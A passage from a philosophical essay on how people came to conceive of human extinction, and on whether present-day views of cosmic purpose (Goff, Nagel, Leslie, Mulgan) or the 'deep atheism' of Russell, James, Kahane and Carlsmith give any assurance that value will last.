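People who believed in plenitude still imagined enormous disasters. In a post for the blog of the *Journal of the History of Ideas*, Moynihan credits the English scientist Robert Hooke with the first unequivocal statement that species had died out. Hooke blamed gigantic earthquakes for the extinctions. Yet he also imagined that a "preceding learned Age", perhaps more knowledgeable than his own, had existed before the last great disaster.

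In *Some Considerations about the Cause of the Universal Deluge*, Halley told the Royal Society on 12 December 1694 that a collision with a comet might have caused the biblical Flood by throwing the sea across the land. He noted that it was much easier to see how this would kill everything that breathed than how Noah would survive. A week later, in *Some Farther Thoughts upon the Same Subject*, he took the advice of someone whose judgement he respected and moved the collision to a time before the first humans. He added that it might have happened "once, or oftner", and that future collisions could even be useful, since they would bury worn-out, stony ground under fresh soil.

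Halley conceded that it might seem hard "to destroy the whole Race" for the benefit of its successors. He answered that it makes no difference to the dying whether they are among the 100,000 victims of a plague year in London or the 25,000 who die there in an ordinary one, and that plague seems terrible only to the survivors. This argument comes close to the equivalence view of extinction. Halley could be calm about the destruction of the race partly because he assumed that it would have successors.

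Moynihan goes further and reads Halley as describing an endless cycle of returning civilisations, but neither of Halley's papers on the comet describes one. The first is about the biblical Flood, and the second places the past collisions before there were any people. Halley assumed that something would follow a collision, not that humans would return. Even this was bold enough that he kept the papers unprinted for thirty years, fearing the clergy would censure him.

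The evidence on Denis Diderot is also mixed. According to the essay for The Conversation, a guest at a dinner party in the 1760s asked him whether humans would go extinct. He said yes, but added that after several million years the "biped animal who carries the name man" would inevitably evolve again. He was less confident in writing. In *D'Alembert's Dream*, a set of dialogues he wrote in 1769, Diderot appears as a character who imagines putting out the sun, killing every plant and animal, and then relighting it. He is certain that new species would arise, but in the translation that *Animal Review* prints, he "cannot swear" that the ones we know would be among them.

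The geologist Charles Lyell held a similar view in the 1830s, after fossils had made past extinctions undeniable. He thought the order of nature was constant, so if the right conditions returned, "the iguanodon might reappear in the woods". Moynihan treats this as a confident prediction and asks why the same reasoning shouldn't cover humans. A few years later, the theologian Edward Nares drew that conclusion: "Here then is no extinction for us". But Lyell wrote "might", and he was describing the return of *genera*, which are groups of related species, so the returning iguanodon would not necessarily belong to a species that had lived before.

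These writers were therefore promising different things. A lost species might itself return, or something like it might appear, or something quite different might arise that was worth just as much. Moynihan defines the old belief broadly enough to include the last of these, and fairly so, because anyone worried about the loss of all value should be satisfied with a replacement of equal worth. But it is much harder to justify confidence in such a replacement by pointing to a law of nature. Relighting Diderot's sun might restore life, and life might consist of moss. (Whether intelligence would evolve again is still a live question in biology.)

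### Apocalypse and extinction

In *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, Moynihan (2020) argues that human extinction was a new idea, different from the end of the world that religious believers had been predicting for thousands of years. In ancient mythologies, he argues, the physical universe never simply carries on after people have gone. Meaning always survives somewhere, in an afterlife, among the gods or in a reborn creation.

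"Apocalypse" comes from a Greek word for revelation. In the Christian story, God separates the good from the wicked and gives everyone what they deserve, so the end of the world completes a moral order. Extinction would end a moral order without completing it. If a comet killed everybody, no one would learn anything from it and the innocent would get no compensation.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Moynihan says that nothing is really at stake in an apocalypse, because the sorting will happen whatever anyone does. That is too strong, because a believer who expects either heaven or hell has more at stake in daily conduct than almost anyone else. But believers don't have to worry about whether goodness will win in the end. Extinction threatens nobody with damnation, but it may leave no goodness. As Moynihan himself says, it ends the moral order of the whole universe only if there is nobody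 elsewhere to continue it.

### How the belief gave way

The belief declined gradually, for several reasons. An early sign came in 1750, when the French surgeon Claude-Nicolas Le Cat published a history of the Earth as a cycle of "ruin and renovation". According to Moynihan, this was conventional enough, except that Le Cat didn't make clear whether people would return after the next ruin. When a shocked reviewer demanded to know, Le Cat answered that the ground already held enough buried men and animals to interest the new inhabitants, "if there be any".

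Baron d'Holbach, an atheist philosopher in Paris, argued more bluntly in 1770 that humans may exist only on Earth and would disappear forever if it were destroyed. He ridiculed the conjecture that beings like us live on other planets. According to the essay in The Conversation, he saw that this conjecture had kept people from recognizing that our species could vanish.

Geology then undermined Aristotle's argument, which relied on an infinite past. By 1800 the French naturalist Georges Cuvier had identified 23 extinct prehistoric species, and evidence from rocks suggested that the Earth had once had no life at all. If species have existed for only a limited time, their survival so far is no sign that they are imperishable. A planet that had once been lifeless could presumably become lifeless again.

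Other planets might still have been full of people, but in 1802 the German astronomer Wilhelm Olbers proposed that the asteroids between Mars and Jupiter were the ruins of a shattered planet. This troubled the political philosopher William Godwin, because it would mean that God had allowed part of creation to become permanently "unoccupied". The mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange tried to work out how large an explosion would be needed to shatter a planet. The asteroids are not the remains of a destroyed planet, but the hypothesis made people consider an example of what plenitude was supposed to rule out.

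Novelists and poets took up the theme soon afterwards. In 1826 Mary Shelley published *The Last Man*, in which a pandemic destroys humanity while the rest of nature continues. Moynihan regards it as the first proper depiction of such an extinction.

Lyell too changed his mind about whether humanity would last. In private notebooks of the late 1850s, when he was already a close friend of Darwin, he wrote that the law of extinction must be "the same for Man & Animals". Moynihan takes this to show that Lyell now understood what was at stake. The notebooks support a smaller claim, because Lyell still believed that intelligence would last and expected "more intellectual beings" to take our place.

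Others never gave up plenitude. In a passage in *The Blanqui Reader*, the French revolutionary Louis-Auguste Blanqui described infinite space as filled with infinitely many globes, with no dark or solitary corners. A later form of this reasoning survives in modern cosmology for anyone who thinks the universe is infinite.

### Whether people had to separate fact from value

Moynihan's main thesis is that people had to separate fact from value before evidence such as fossils could change their minds. As long as they assumed that what *ought* to exist *will* exist, they could accept any amount of evidence about comets and extinct species without concluding that everything worthwhile might end. He credits Enlightenment philosophy, above all Kant's, with the decisive step. Kant held that moral norms are rules that rational beings impose on themselves, not features of the natural world. Once people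 accepted this, they could see that values would disappear along with those who upheld them, and that only those who upheld them were responsible for protecting them.

This must be partly right, because nobody can fear the loss of all value while believing the universe guarantees that value will survive. Halley's readers, who wanted to know what his hollow globes were for, and the reviewer who was shocked by Le Cat do seem to have believed in something like that guarantee.

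But the thesis combines two separations, and only the one between what is good and what happens is necessary. Giving up the guarantee means accepting that good things may not happen or last. A person can accept this whether or not they follow Kant, because it doesn't require any view about where goodness comes from. Moore thought that goodness was entirely independent of human choices, but this doesn't imply that good things last. Someone can equally believe that humans create all value and that humans will recur for ever.

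The chronology also rules out Kant's own account of norms as a precondition for the idea of extinction, because Le Cat's joke and d'Holbach's warning both came before Kant published the *Critique of Pure Reason* in 1781. Moynihan's view allows for such forerunners, since he calls Kant the culmination of a longer process.

A further difficulty is that some people believed in plenitude without relying on value. The 80,000 Hours interview acknowledges that many pagan writers were fairly indifferent to humanity's importance and still expected humanity to return. Separating fact from value would not have changed their minds. They needed evidence that the past is finite, or that some possibilities occur only once. Lyell is also an awkward case. In the same book that mentions the iguanodon, he described the arrival of human reason as a "moral" and not a "physical" event, and he used this sharp distinction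 to protect his belief in nature's constancy.

Finally, several of the main sources cited for the thesis were less dogmatic than it requires. Galileo's characters doubted that there were people on the Moon, and Halley, Diderot and Lyell all hedged. The belief that value would return looks more like a comfortable default that few people had any reason to question than something that made permanent loss unthinkable, though a default can still explain why nobody worried.

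### Torres's rival history and the ancient evidence

In Salon's *We're all gonna die!*, Torres divides the history differently, separating temporary or *weak* extinction from permanent or *strong* extinction. Some ancient Greeks believed in weak extinction. Xenophanes, born around 570 BC, knew of marine fossils found on Malta and Paros, and inferred that the Earth alternates between wet phases, when everyone drowns, and dry phases, when humanity returns. Empedocles and the Stoics proposed similar cycles.

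According to Torres, Christianity then made even temporary extinction inconceivable. Christians believed that every person has an immortal soul, so humanity as a whole must be immortal too, and that God's plan for the world can't be completed without people. Unlike plenitude, these beliefs would rule out human extinction even if Earth were the only inhabited planet and nothing ever evolved twice. They also fit Halley's decision to move his comet's collision to before humans existed.

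Torres dates the great change to the nineteenth century, later than Moynihan does, and gives two causes. Educated people lost their religion, and in the 1850s physicists realised that the second law of thermodynamics means the sun will burn out and the universe will end in a lifeless equilibrium. Torres thinks earlier stories about killer comets had little serious basis. D'Holbach is a clear exception to the claim that the idea of permanent extinction first appeared in Western thought in the nineteenth century. But Torres explains well why physics was so unsettling. If a comet destroyed one planet, a believer in plenitude could still point to the others, but none would be left once the whole universe had run down.

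Neither historian offers an ancient author who clearly expected permanent extinction. The most promising candidate is Lucretius, a Roman poet and materialist who wrote that our world is ageing and will fall apart. But he also wrote that nothing in creation is unique and that other worlds must have peoples of their own. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Moynihan says his confidence would be shaken by a writer from 300 BC with as much insight into humanity's future as Toby Ord, who wrote a 2020 book on existential risk. He admits that this is a demanding test. A single sentence would be enough if it said that human beings might vanish and that nothing like them would ever exist again anywhere. Most of what ancient people thought is lost, though, and Moynihan compares the written record to the fossil record, in which the oldest known specimen is seldom the first animal of its kind.

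## Present-day arguments that the universe tends towards value

Several philosophers have argued in recent decades that the universe contains life and minds partly because these things are valuable, though few today would defend the old belief that the universe is as full of worth as it can be. Their view is a form of *teleology*, the view that nature, or part of it, is directed towards ends. Philip Goff argues for it from physics, and Thomas Nagel from the reality of good and bad. John Leslie thinks that the world exists because it is good that it should. Tim Mulgan thinks that the universe has a purpose, but that human beings don't matter to it.

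All four believe in something close to what Kahane calls grounded correspondence, in which things happen partly because of their value. If they are right, minds did not arise by luck alone. But it would not follow that minds are any safer, because a process that is very good at producing something may do nothing to preserve it.

### Fine-tuning as evidence of purpose

In *Purposeful universe*, Goff bases his argument on *fine-tuning*, the fact that physical constants had to fall within narrow ranges for life to arise. His most striking example is the cosmological constant, which measures the force that speeds up the universe's expansion. If it had been slightly larger, matter would have flown apart too quickly to form stars or planets. If it had been less than zero, the universe would have collapsed in a split second.

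Goff's explanation, the *value-selection hypothesis*, is that some of the constants have the values they do "because they allow for a universe containing things of significant value" (from his 2023 book *Why?*, quoted in Tallis's *Does the Cosmos Have a Purpose?*). The rival hypothesis is that the constants fell in the right range by chance.

We can compare the two by asking how probable the evidence would be if each were true, which statisticians call the *likelihood* of the hypothesis. Bayes' theorem then gives a rule for changing one's mind:

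odds after seeing the evidence = odds before × (likelihood of value selection ÷ likelihood of chance)

Goff puts the likelihood of chance below 1 in 10¹³⁶, and calls this a conservative estimate. The other numbers below are invented, and deliberately unfriendly to him. Suppose a sceptic starts out thinking that value selection is a billion billion times less probable than chance (odds of 10⁻¹⁸). The sceptic also thinks that even if something did select the constants for their value, there would be only one chance in a million (10⁻⁶) of getting constants that allow life. The calculation is then:

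10⁻¹⁸ × (10⁻⁶ ÷ 10⁻¹³⁶) = 10¹¹²

So the sceptic should end up favouring value selection by 10¹¹² to 1, which means that ordinary scepticism about cosmic purpose doesn't change the conclusion. To resist it, a critic has to reject Goff's figure for chance, offer a third hypothesis, or hold that value selection is so absurd that its starting odds are even lower.

Every possible set of constants is improbable, so improbability can't be the whole argument. Goff points out that we don't suspect cheating when a stranger wins the lottery, because somebody had to win, but we do when the winner is the partner of the person who runs it, because that winner was special before the draw. He thinks that constants allowing life are special in the same way, because life has objective value and a universe of only hydrogen would have much less.

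This makes the argument depend on the source of value as well as on physics. If things are valuable only because of people's attitudes, it is hard to see how their value could have influenced anything at the beginning of the universe, when there were no people.

A common response to fine-tuning is that nobody should be surprised by it, since we wouldn't be here to notice if the constants hadn't allowed life. Leslie answered that if a firing squad of expert marksmen kept missing you for an hour, you would want an explanation, even though you couldn't have wondered about it if they had hit you. That seems right, because the fact that you could only have observed one outcome doesn't explain why it occurred.

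### The multiverse reply

A better response is that there may be an enormous number of universes with different constants. If there were 10¹⁴⁰ of them, and each had a 1 in 10¹³⁶ chance of allowing life, about 10,000 would allow it by luck. Any living things would find themselves in one of those.

Goff accepted this explanation for a long time, but now thinks it rests on a mistake. He argues that we should always use the most specific evidence we have. If a prosecutor tells the jury that the accused always carries a knife, but not that it is a butter knife, the jury will draw the wrong conclusion from a true statement. Similarly, we know that *this* universe allows life, not just that *some* universe does, and the existence of other universes doesn't make it any more probable that this one would.

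He illustrates the mistake with a casino. You walk in, and the first person you see keeps winning at roulette. It would be silly to conclude that the casino must be full tonight. A full casino makes it more likely that someone is winning, but it doesn't affect the luck of the person in front of you. Ian Hacking named this error the *inverse gambler's fallacy* in 1987. Palonen (2008), in *Bayesian considerations on the multiverse explanation of cosmic fine-tuning*, argues, like Goff, that the existence of many universes doesn't make the fine-tuning of this one any more likely than the existence of a single universe does.

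Defenders of the multiverse point out that you could have walked in on a losing player, whereas nobody could observe a universe without life. Goff responds by adding a sniper who will shoot you as you enter unless the first player you see is having an extraordinary run of luck. You then couldn't observe a losing player either, but seeing a winner still wouldn't be evidence that many other people are playing.

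But a small change to the story reverses the result. Suppose you are asleep in a back office, and the staff will wake you only if someone at any table has an extraordinary run, and will then take you to that table. If you wake up, you have evidence that the casino is full, because more players gave you more chances to be woken. In Goff's version, you were going to see the first table no matter who was winning.

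Goff's version of the casino is the right analogy if we could only ever have existed in this particular universe, but the other version is closer if life in any universe would have included observers like us. *The Fine-Tuning Argument* (2015) makes the related point that inferring a multiverse from fine-tuning requires counting any universe with the same properties as ours as our universe, which doesn't follow from the fact that observers can only exist where life is possible.

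That is a real gap in the case for a multiverse, but Goff goes too far in treating the matter as closed. *Cosmic Fine Tuning and the Multiverse Hypothesis* (2012) also uses Bayes' theorem, and concludes that a multiverse is more credible than a single fine-tuned universe, by a margin that grows with the degree of fine-tuning. Both sides agree that the reasoning in Goff's casino is bad, but they disagree about whether the universe is like that casino, which Bayes' theorem can't settle.

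There might also be evidence for other universes that is independent of fine-tuning. Many physicists think the universe began with a burst of extremely rapid expansion, and some argue that this expansion always continues somewhere, so new "bubble" universes keep forming. Goff answers that this would help explain fine-tuning only if the constants differed between bubbles, and that there is no empirical evidence that they do.

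### Whether the odds mean anything

The figure of 1 in 10¹³⁶ is unlike the odds in a lottery because nobody has watched a universe's constants being drawn at random. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) lists five difficulties with such figures. We can observe only one universe, and anyone calculating the odds has to decide how probability is spread over the possible values, how far each constant could have varied, how finely to divide that range, and what to do if the range is infinite.

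The choice of range alone can produce almost any answer. Suppose that life needs some constant to lie between 1 and 2, and that every value in the range was equally likely:

| Range the constant could have had | Chance of allowing life |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 0 to 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 0 to 10¹³⁶ | 1 in 10¹³⁶ |
| 0 upwards, without limit | 0 |

The last row is the most awkward because, with no upper limit, the chance would be zero even if life could tolerate any value from 1 to a trillion. A universe where life could tolerate a very wide range of constants would then look just as miraculous as a finely tuned one, which suggests that the method is flawed. A physical theory may give reasons for preferring one range to another, but the odds would then depend on how good those reasons are.

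The range of constants that allows life might also be wider than people have thought. Tallis cites a 2019 review by the physicist Fred Adams, which found that the universe is "surprisingly resilient in its fundamental parameters" and not fully optimised for life. If the chance of suitable constants were one in a thousand, the unfriendly sceptic in the calculation above would end up with odds of 10⁻²¹ and be more confident in chance as the explanation than before.

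Fine-tuning may still need an explanation. We would be suspicious if the firing squad missed, even if we couldn't calculate the odds. But Goff's argument is supposed to overwhelm any reasonable doubt about purpose, so he needs the probability of fine-tuning by chance to be both tiny and meaningful.

### Suffering and the limited designer

The rule about using the most specific evidence is also a problem for the view that something good chose the constants. We know that this universe allows life, but also that nearly all of it is uninhabitable and that life here developed through hundreds of millions of years of starvation and disease. We wouldn't expect an all-powerful and perfectly good designer to do it that way.

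Goff takes this evidence as seriously as fine-tuning. He considers the reply of the philosopher Richard Swinburne, who argues that a world without danger would have no room for courage or deep compassion. Goff grants that this would be a loss, but denies that God would have the right to cause suffering in order to avoid it, just as a doctor has no right to kill one patient and use the organs to save five. He concludes that there is a purpose behind the universe but no all-powerful, good God, and suggests several things that could take God's place:

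- **A limited designer**, who wanted to create intelligent life directly but could only start a universe with the right physics and wait.
- **Teleological laws**, which are laws of nature with goals built into them and no mind behind them.
- **A conscious universe** with goals of its own. Goff prefers this view, called *cosmopsychism*, because it explains the purpose without adding anything outside the universe.

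In *The best books on Cosmic Purpose*, an interview with Warburton, Goff describes the resulting universe as a mix of design and accident. He attributes the fine-tuning to the design and the pointless suffering to the accidents.

This fits the evidence, but if we can credit whatever is good to the purpose and blame whatever is bad on its limits, it would fit a much worse universe almost as well. Tallis doubts that cosmic purpose makes sense. The purposes we know about belong to particular creatures, come and go within a lifetime, and often conflict, as those of predators and prey do. He also finds it hard to believe that the universe could, in its first split second, have foreseen life billions of years later and adjusted itself accordingly. This is a good objection to a conscious universe, but it doesn't apply to laws with no mind behind them.

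### Nagel's argument from the reality of value

Laws of that kind are the main proposal of Nagel (2012), in *Mind and Cosmos*. Nagel is an atheist, and he has no interest in explaining life by a multiverse, which he calls "a cop-out". He starts instead from *value realism*, the view that some judgements about good and bad are true in their own right and not because of anyone's attitudes. If you give someone an aspirin because headaches are bad, you are responding to a reason that really exists. His argument then goes roughly as follows:

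1. Value came into the world with life. Things can go well or badly for a bacterium, but not for a rock. Later came animals with experiences, and later still creatures that could recognise reasons.
2. The existence of value, and of creatures that recognise it, is too remarkable to be an accident.
3. To explain something, it isn't enough to give its causes. We have to show why something *of that kind* was likely.
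4. On the Darwinian account, value is only a side effect of whatever helped organisms to reproduce.
5. So there is probably something more at work, and a natural tendency to produce beings with a good of their own would be the right sort of thing.

In *Explaining Value*, Lott (2014) recounts the example Nagel uses for step 3. Someone types 3 + 5 into a pocket calculator and it displays 8. The movement of electrons explains why that shape lit up, but not why the calculator gave the right answer. To explain that, we have to mention the rules of arithmetic it follows and the designer who built it to follow them. Nagel wants an explanation of life that similarly mentions value, and he proposes that "there is life because life is a necessary condition of value."

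Nagel says such a law requires physics to leave several possible next states open at any moment, each with some probability. The teleological law would then make some of these states more probable than physics alone would, because they lead towards complex, living systems.

Suppose that life requires ten chemical steps in a row, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance. The chance of all ten is 1 in 10³⁰. If a teleological law raised the chance of each step to 1 in 100, the chance of all ten would be 1 in 10²⁰, which is ten billion times more likely. Strangely, the increase would depend on where each step might eventually lead, rather than anything about the molecules at the time. Nagel says he isn't sure that this idea makes sense, and he offers it "without positive conviction".

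In Nagel's view, nature tends towards producing beings for whom things can be good or bad. He denies that it tends towards the *good*, because life brought pain into the world along with pleasure. His view deals with the problem of suffering more simply than Goff's, since a law of this sort gives no reason to expect a happy world. But it offers much less to anyone who hopes that the universe favours us.

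### Objections to Nagel

In a blog post also called *Mind and Cosmos* (2013), the physicist Sean Carroll objects that Nagel's laws would conflict with physics. If known physics would never have produced minds, at some point particles must have stopped behaving as physics predicts. Carroll asks when this happened and whether energy was still conserved.

Nagel can reply that his law only changes the odds and never makes a particle do anything physics forbids, but modern physics predicts the odds precisely too. In the example above, a chemist who ran one of the steps many times would see it happen ten times as often as physics predicts. Nagel's idea ought to be testable, but he doesn't say how large the effect is or where to look for it, so nobody can test it yet. Carroll also asks why a tendency towards minds would be a better place to stop explaining than the ordinary laws of physics. A tendency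 with no further explanation is also a brute fact, so it should be unsatisfying if brute facts are.

Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, complains in the London Review of Books that Nagel speaks of a "problem of probability" for evolution without giving any numbers. Nagel wonders whether chance mutations have had enough time to produce complex organisms. Biologists have worked on such questions for a century. A table published in 1915 showed that a gene giving a 1 per cent advantage can establish itself in a population in about a thousand generations. In 1994, Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger estimated pessimistically that natural selection could turn a flat patch of light-sensitive skin into a focusing eye in a few hundred thousand years. Godfrey-Smith accepts that the origin of life is still poorly understood, so Nagel has a stronger case there.

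His broader criticism is that Nagel wants a reassuring account of our origins, and that wanting one is no evidence that it is true. He compares Nagel with William James, who was troubled a century earlier by physicists' prediction that all life would eventually die out and leave no trace, and who hoped for a different ending. He thinks that Nagel is entitled only to hope that a reassuring account is true, but that Nagel insists it is.

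Lott has the most damaging objection, because it grants Nagel nearly everything. Even if there are objective values and the physical sciences can't account for them, it doesn't follow that values explain how life arose. Lott compares this with our understanding of living things. Cell division is reproduction in an amoeba but maintains the body in a human, and we can't tell which is happening from the chemistry alone, without knowing what part the process plays in the life of that kind of creature. So biology may need an idea of function that chemistry lacks, but this is no reason to doubt that amoebas evolved in the ordinary way. Similarly, we might need the idea of goodness to understand people, but not to explain where they came from.

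Nagel would call this giving up on a single picture of reality in which everything fits together. Lott shares his dissatisfaction with the thought that value is a lucky accident, but suspects that we may be asking for a kind of explanation that doesn't exist. This seems right, and it means that Nagel's argument depends mostly on step 2, because someone who can tolerate a lucky accident can be a value realist without revising the theory of evolution.

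### Leslie's world that exists because it should

In *An interview with John Leslie* (Lougheed 2025), Leslie sets out an even bolder view, which he has defended since the 1970s, about why anything exists at all. We normally explain a thing by pointing to other things, as when we explain a pot by pointing to the potter who made it. We can't explain existence as a whole this way, because there is nothing outside it to point to.

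But Leslie thinks that some truths would hold even if nothing existed. One is that it would be unfortunate for there to be nothing when there could have been something good. There would then be a need for a good world, and Leslie proposes that this need could itself have produced one. No God would have to notice the need and act on it. If there is a God, he exists for the same reason as everything else. Leslie has called this view *extreme axiarchism*, from the idea that value rules the world, and more recently "Platonic creation".

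The obvious objection is that needs don't make things happen. A starving child's need for food doesn't produce any. Leslie answers that a stronger need can overrule a weaker one. For example, it might be so important for people to make free decisions that the world has to allow wars. He also argues that it would be no more complicated for a need to create something than for it to fail to. J. L. Mackie, who didn't believe in objective values, found no contradiction in the theory and called it "a formidable rival" to belief in a benevolent Creator. Leslie concedes that intrinsic value might be as fictitious as dragons, in which case his theory fails.

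If value creates whatever it can, one would expect something far better than a universe of mostly empty space. *Does the Universe exist because it ought to?* (Puccetti 1993) objects that our universe could certainly be better than it is. Leslie agrees that a single universe like ours would be far too little. He thinks reality consists of infinitely many minds, each eternally contemplating everything worth contemplating. Taliaferro, reviewing *Immortality Defended* in 2008, quotes Leslie's claim that "the world's patterns are nothing but divine thought-patterns". On this view our universe only has to be worth thinking about, even if it isn't the best possible one.

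This moves the problem of suffering but doesn't obviously solve it. If a child dying of cancer is only a pattern in a divine mind, the child's pain is still real, and it is unclear why a mind of infinite worth would be better for containing it. Human freedom doesn't help explain cancer either. If one can always invoke a stronger need to explain why some good thing is missing, it is hard to say what sort of world would count against the theory.

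### Mulgan's purpose without us

Mulgan explains our suffering differently, by arguing that the universe isn't for us. In *Purpose in the Universe* (2015), he borrows believers' arguments that the existence of the universe, its friendliness to life and the experiences of mystics all point to a purpose. He then uses atheists' arguments about evil, the size of the universe and the variety of religions to argue that this purpose doesn't concern human beings. He calls this view *ananthropocentric purposivism*. Forrest (2017), in *Review of 'Purpose in the Universe'*, summarises it as the view that it is as if there were a God with a good purpose in which we do not feature.

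In the interview with Warburton, Goff says that, in Mulgan's view, humans are an accidental by-product on the way to a greater form of life and intelligence. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a Christian philosopher, sees a difficulty with one of Mulgan's reasons for thinking that we don't matter, which is that our rational and moral capacities are so limited. Any finite being will be limited compared with some better one, so the same reasoning would imply that our superiors don't matter, and neither do theirs. Mulgan could rely instead on the argument from evil, since more advanced creatures might not suffer as we do.

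Goff's own, simpler objection is that all suffering matters, including that of ants if they can suffer, so the existence of greater beings wouldn't make ours unimportant. A perfectly good purpose would take our suffering into account. Mulgan can explain why an *indifferent* purpose would let us suffer, but he also needs the purpose to be good, and it is hard for a purpose to be both.

### Producing value and keeping it

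Even if one of these views is true, a law that makes minds likely to arise need not protect the minds that already exist. In a galaxy where civilisations appear at random, once every million years on average, and each lasts 10,000 years, there is about a 1 per cent chance that one exists at any given time. If a law made civilisations appear a hundred times as often, the galaxy would contain one civilisation on average, but because they appear at random, it would still be empty about 37 per cent of the time. Each civilisation would also still die after 10,000 years.

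Under Nagel's laws, if life on Earth ended, the tendency towards value would still operate wherever chemistry allowed, so something of value would be more likely to arise again than on the ordinary view. This is only a weak reason to expect value to return, and it would no longer apply if the conditions for life disappeared everywhere. Any beings that did arise could suffer as well as flourish. Nagel never suggests that his laws prevent disasters such as asteroid strikes or wars. He says that the universe has become capable, in some respects, of choosing its own path, but that this choice is spread over a vast number of individual beings, which means that what happens next depends partly on us.

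In Goff's theory, the purpose's known effect was to fix the physical constants at the beginning of the universe. The constants still allow life, but they don't prevent any particular extinction, and stars eventually burn out under the same physics that lets them form. A designer who couldn't create people without millions of years of disease might well be unable to save them from the next disease. Goff himself says there is "no guarantee" that the purpose will overcome the world's suffering. He recommends hope, much as James did, and thinks our lives would mean more if we could contribute to the purpose.

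In any case, fine-tuning is at most evidence that something intended minds to arise, not that it intended them to last forever, so it can't guarantee that they will. If the universe had been designed to sustain minds forever, we would expect stars to last longer.

On Mulgan's view, something of great value other than humanity may be safe. If the universe's purpose is certain to succeed, human extinction wouldn't prevent that, which could give some comfort to a believer who cared about value in general. But the existence of a purpose doesn't guarantee its success. Mulgan leaves open whether a God or an impersonal principle is behind the purpose, and an impersonal principle could be as limited as Goff's designer. It is also conceivable that the greater beings are supposed to descend from us, in which case our extinction might greatly affect whether the purpose is achieved, even though the purpose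 isn't about us.

Only Leslie offers anything like a guarantee. Leslie, in *Immortality Defended*, describes three ways in which we might be immortal:

- **Our lives exist permanently as parts of a four-dimensional whole.** Past and future times are then as real as distant places. This would answer the fear that extinction wipes out the value of the past, but it preserves past agony just as securely, and it adds nothing after the last person dies.
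- **A single infinite mind lives everybody's life**, so something of us carries on when any one of us dies.
- **We have an afterlife inside that mind.** Of the three, only this one would give a person new experiences after death.

Even without an afterlife, the infinite minds would go on contemplating everything worth contemplating, so the universe could never lose all its value. Human extinction would then be a small event on the cosmic scale. Leslie nonetheless wrote *The End of the World*, a book on the science and ethics of human extinction. A person can consistently think that reality as a whole is safe and still want humanity to survive. His concern about extinction is also prudent, because he regards the theory that implies this safety as speculation.

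## The view that nothing in nature protects value

Many thinkers reject every kind of cosmic purpose, including Leslie's, and with it any guarantee that value will last. On their view, the purposeless causes that produced minds could also destroy them, and this is no less likely because it would be terrible. They disagree about whether people can do anything to prevent it.

### Russell and James

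In *A Free Man's Worship*, Bertrand Russell (1903) gave the best-known statement of this view. He described human beings as the outcome of "accidental collocations of atoms" and thought that everything they achieved would perish with the solar system. He considered this so nearly certain that any philosophy that denied it would fail.

Russell didn't think people could save what they value, so he advised them to stop longing for things that can't last, to keep their ideals anyway, and to be kind to one another in the short time available. He scorned people who admire power for its own sake. He thought that the forces that will destroy everything good are stronger than we are but not better for it, and that an ideal is no less worth having because what it aims at will be destroyed.

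In 1929 he distanced himself from the essay, saying it depended on a more Platonic metaphysics than he then believed in. But its gloomy predictions depend on physics rather than on that metaphysics.

The American philosopher William James, in *Pragmatism* (1907), asks what difference it makes whether God or blind matter runs the world. He thinks it would make none if the world ended this minute, because people would have had the same joys and sorrows either way, and nothing could take the joys back. The difference lies in the future. If physicists were right about the end of all life, nothing precious would influence whatever came next. A God might let the world burn or freeze, but would fulfil the same ideals somewhere else. James therefore objects that materialism is "not a permanent warrant for our more ideal interests".

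Russell thought that the past, at least, could not be lost. He wrote of people's good and evil becoming eternal "by the immortality of the past", so he would not have agreed with Anders that extinction makes it as if the dead had never existed. James seems to have been undecided. He called the past a gift that can't be taken back, but he quoted with approval Arthur Balfour's prediction that immortal deeds will one day be "as though they had never been".

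James expected some of his audience to reply that sane people don't worry about anything so remote. He answered that only shallow minds take such short views, which criticizes those people more than it answers their objection. A better answer would have been that a loss is no smaller for being far off, though people may be able to do less about it.

Twelve years earlier, in *Is Life Worth Living?*, James had told a Harvard audience that nature is "a moral multiverse", since all the good we know comes from it, and so does all the evil. He thought the despair this causes is a religious problem, which afflicts people who expect nature to express a loving spirit and then see what it is like. Someone who drops that expectation can take the world piece by piece, enjoying the good parts and fighting particular evils without having to account for evil in general. James regarded this as an honest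 halfway stage, and hoped his listeners would go on to trust in an unseen spiritual order.

### What the complaint about indifference amounts to

Kahane doubts that a caring spirit is what people miss when they call the universe indifferent. If a kindly civilisation elsewhere in the galaxy were watching us, cheering our triumphs and weeping over every child with cancer but never helping, few people would stop calling the universe indifferent. Kahane argues that people want the causes at work in the world to favour good over bad reliably, whether or not anybody out there has feelings about it.

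By that standard the universe is not completely indifferent, since natural selection has blindly produced some value. Kahane also grants that, for all anyone knows, enough civilisations are thriving across the cosmos to make it very good overall. The remaining complaint is that horrific and undeserved suffering is common, and that people need a lot of luck to avoid it.

The concession about evolution gives less reassurance about the future than it seems to. Kahane says nobody knows how robust these tendencies towards value are. He also mentions a tendency in the other direction, the second law of thermodynamics, which is much better established than any tendency towards love.

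Kahane nonetheless thinks it is a mistake to wish for a different sort of universe. Someone might wish that history had gone as it did, with its plagues and massacres, but that some hidden plan justified them. Kahane finds this wish repugnant, because in such a world it would have been right to let the Holocaust happen. He likens it to wishing that Nazi ideology had been correct so that history would have gone well.

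Someone might more naturally wish that these horrors had never happened, but then neither the victims nor anyone now alive would exist. Which people are born depends on which of their ancestors met, so preventing a single massacre in the Stone Age would have replaced almost everyone who has lived since. A universe that favoured the good from the beginning would therefore have contained different children, rather than sparing the child with cancer.

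This is a strong reason not to wish for such a universe on the victims' behalf, at least if their lives were worth living. Someone who holds the total view can still wish for it. Kahane agrees that such a universe would be better, though not for the victims.

The argument also concerns the past. If nature began to protect value tomorrow, that would not undo anyone's existence. Kahane dismisses this idea as crude wish-fulfilment, because millions of years of agony would have gone unprevented and the protection would have begun just when we appeared. That would be arbitrary, but it would still help. He is more sympathetic to the idea that people could start making the world match what is good, though he calls this almost as fantastic as a miracle.

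### Deep atheism

In *Deep atheism and AI risk* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses *deep atheism* to mean a basic mistrust of Nature, including bare intelligence, as a source of good outcomes. What he calls shallow atheism rejects only the all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God, so a shallow atheist can still rely on evolution, progress or reason to make things turn out well. A deep atheist looks for such substitutes for God and gives them up too.

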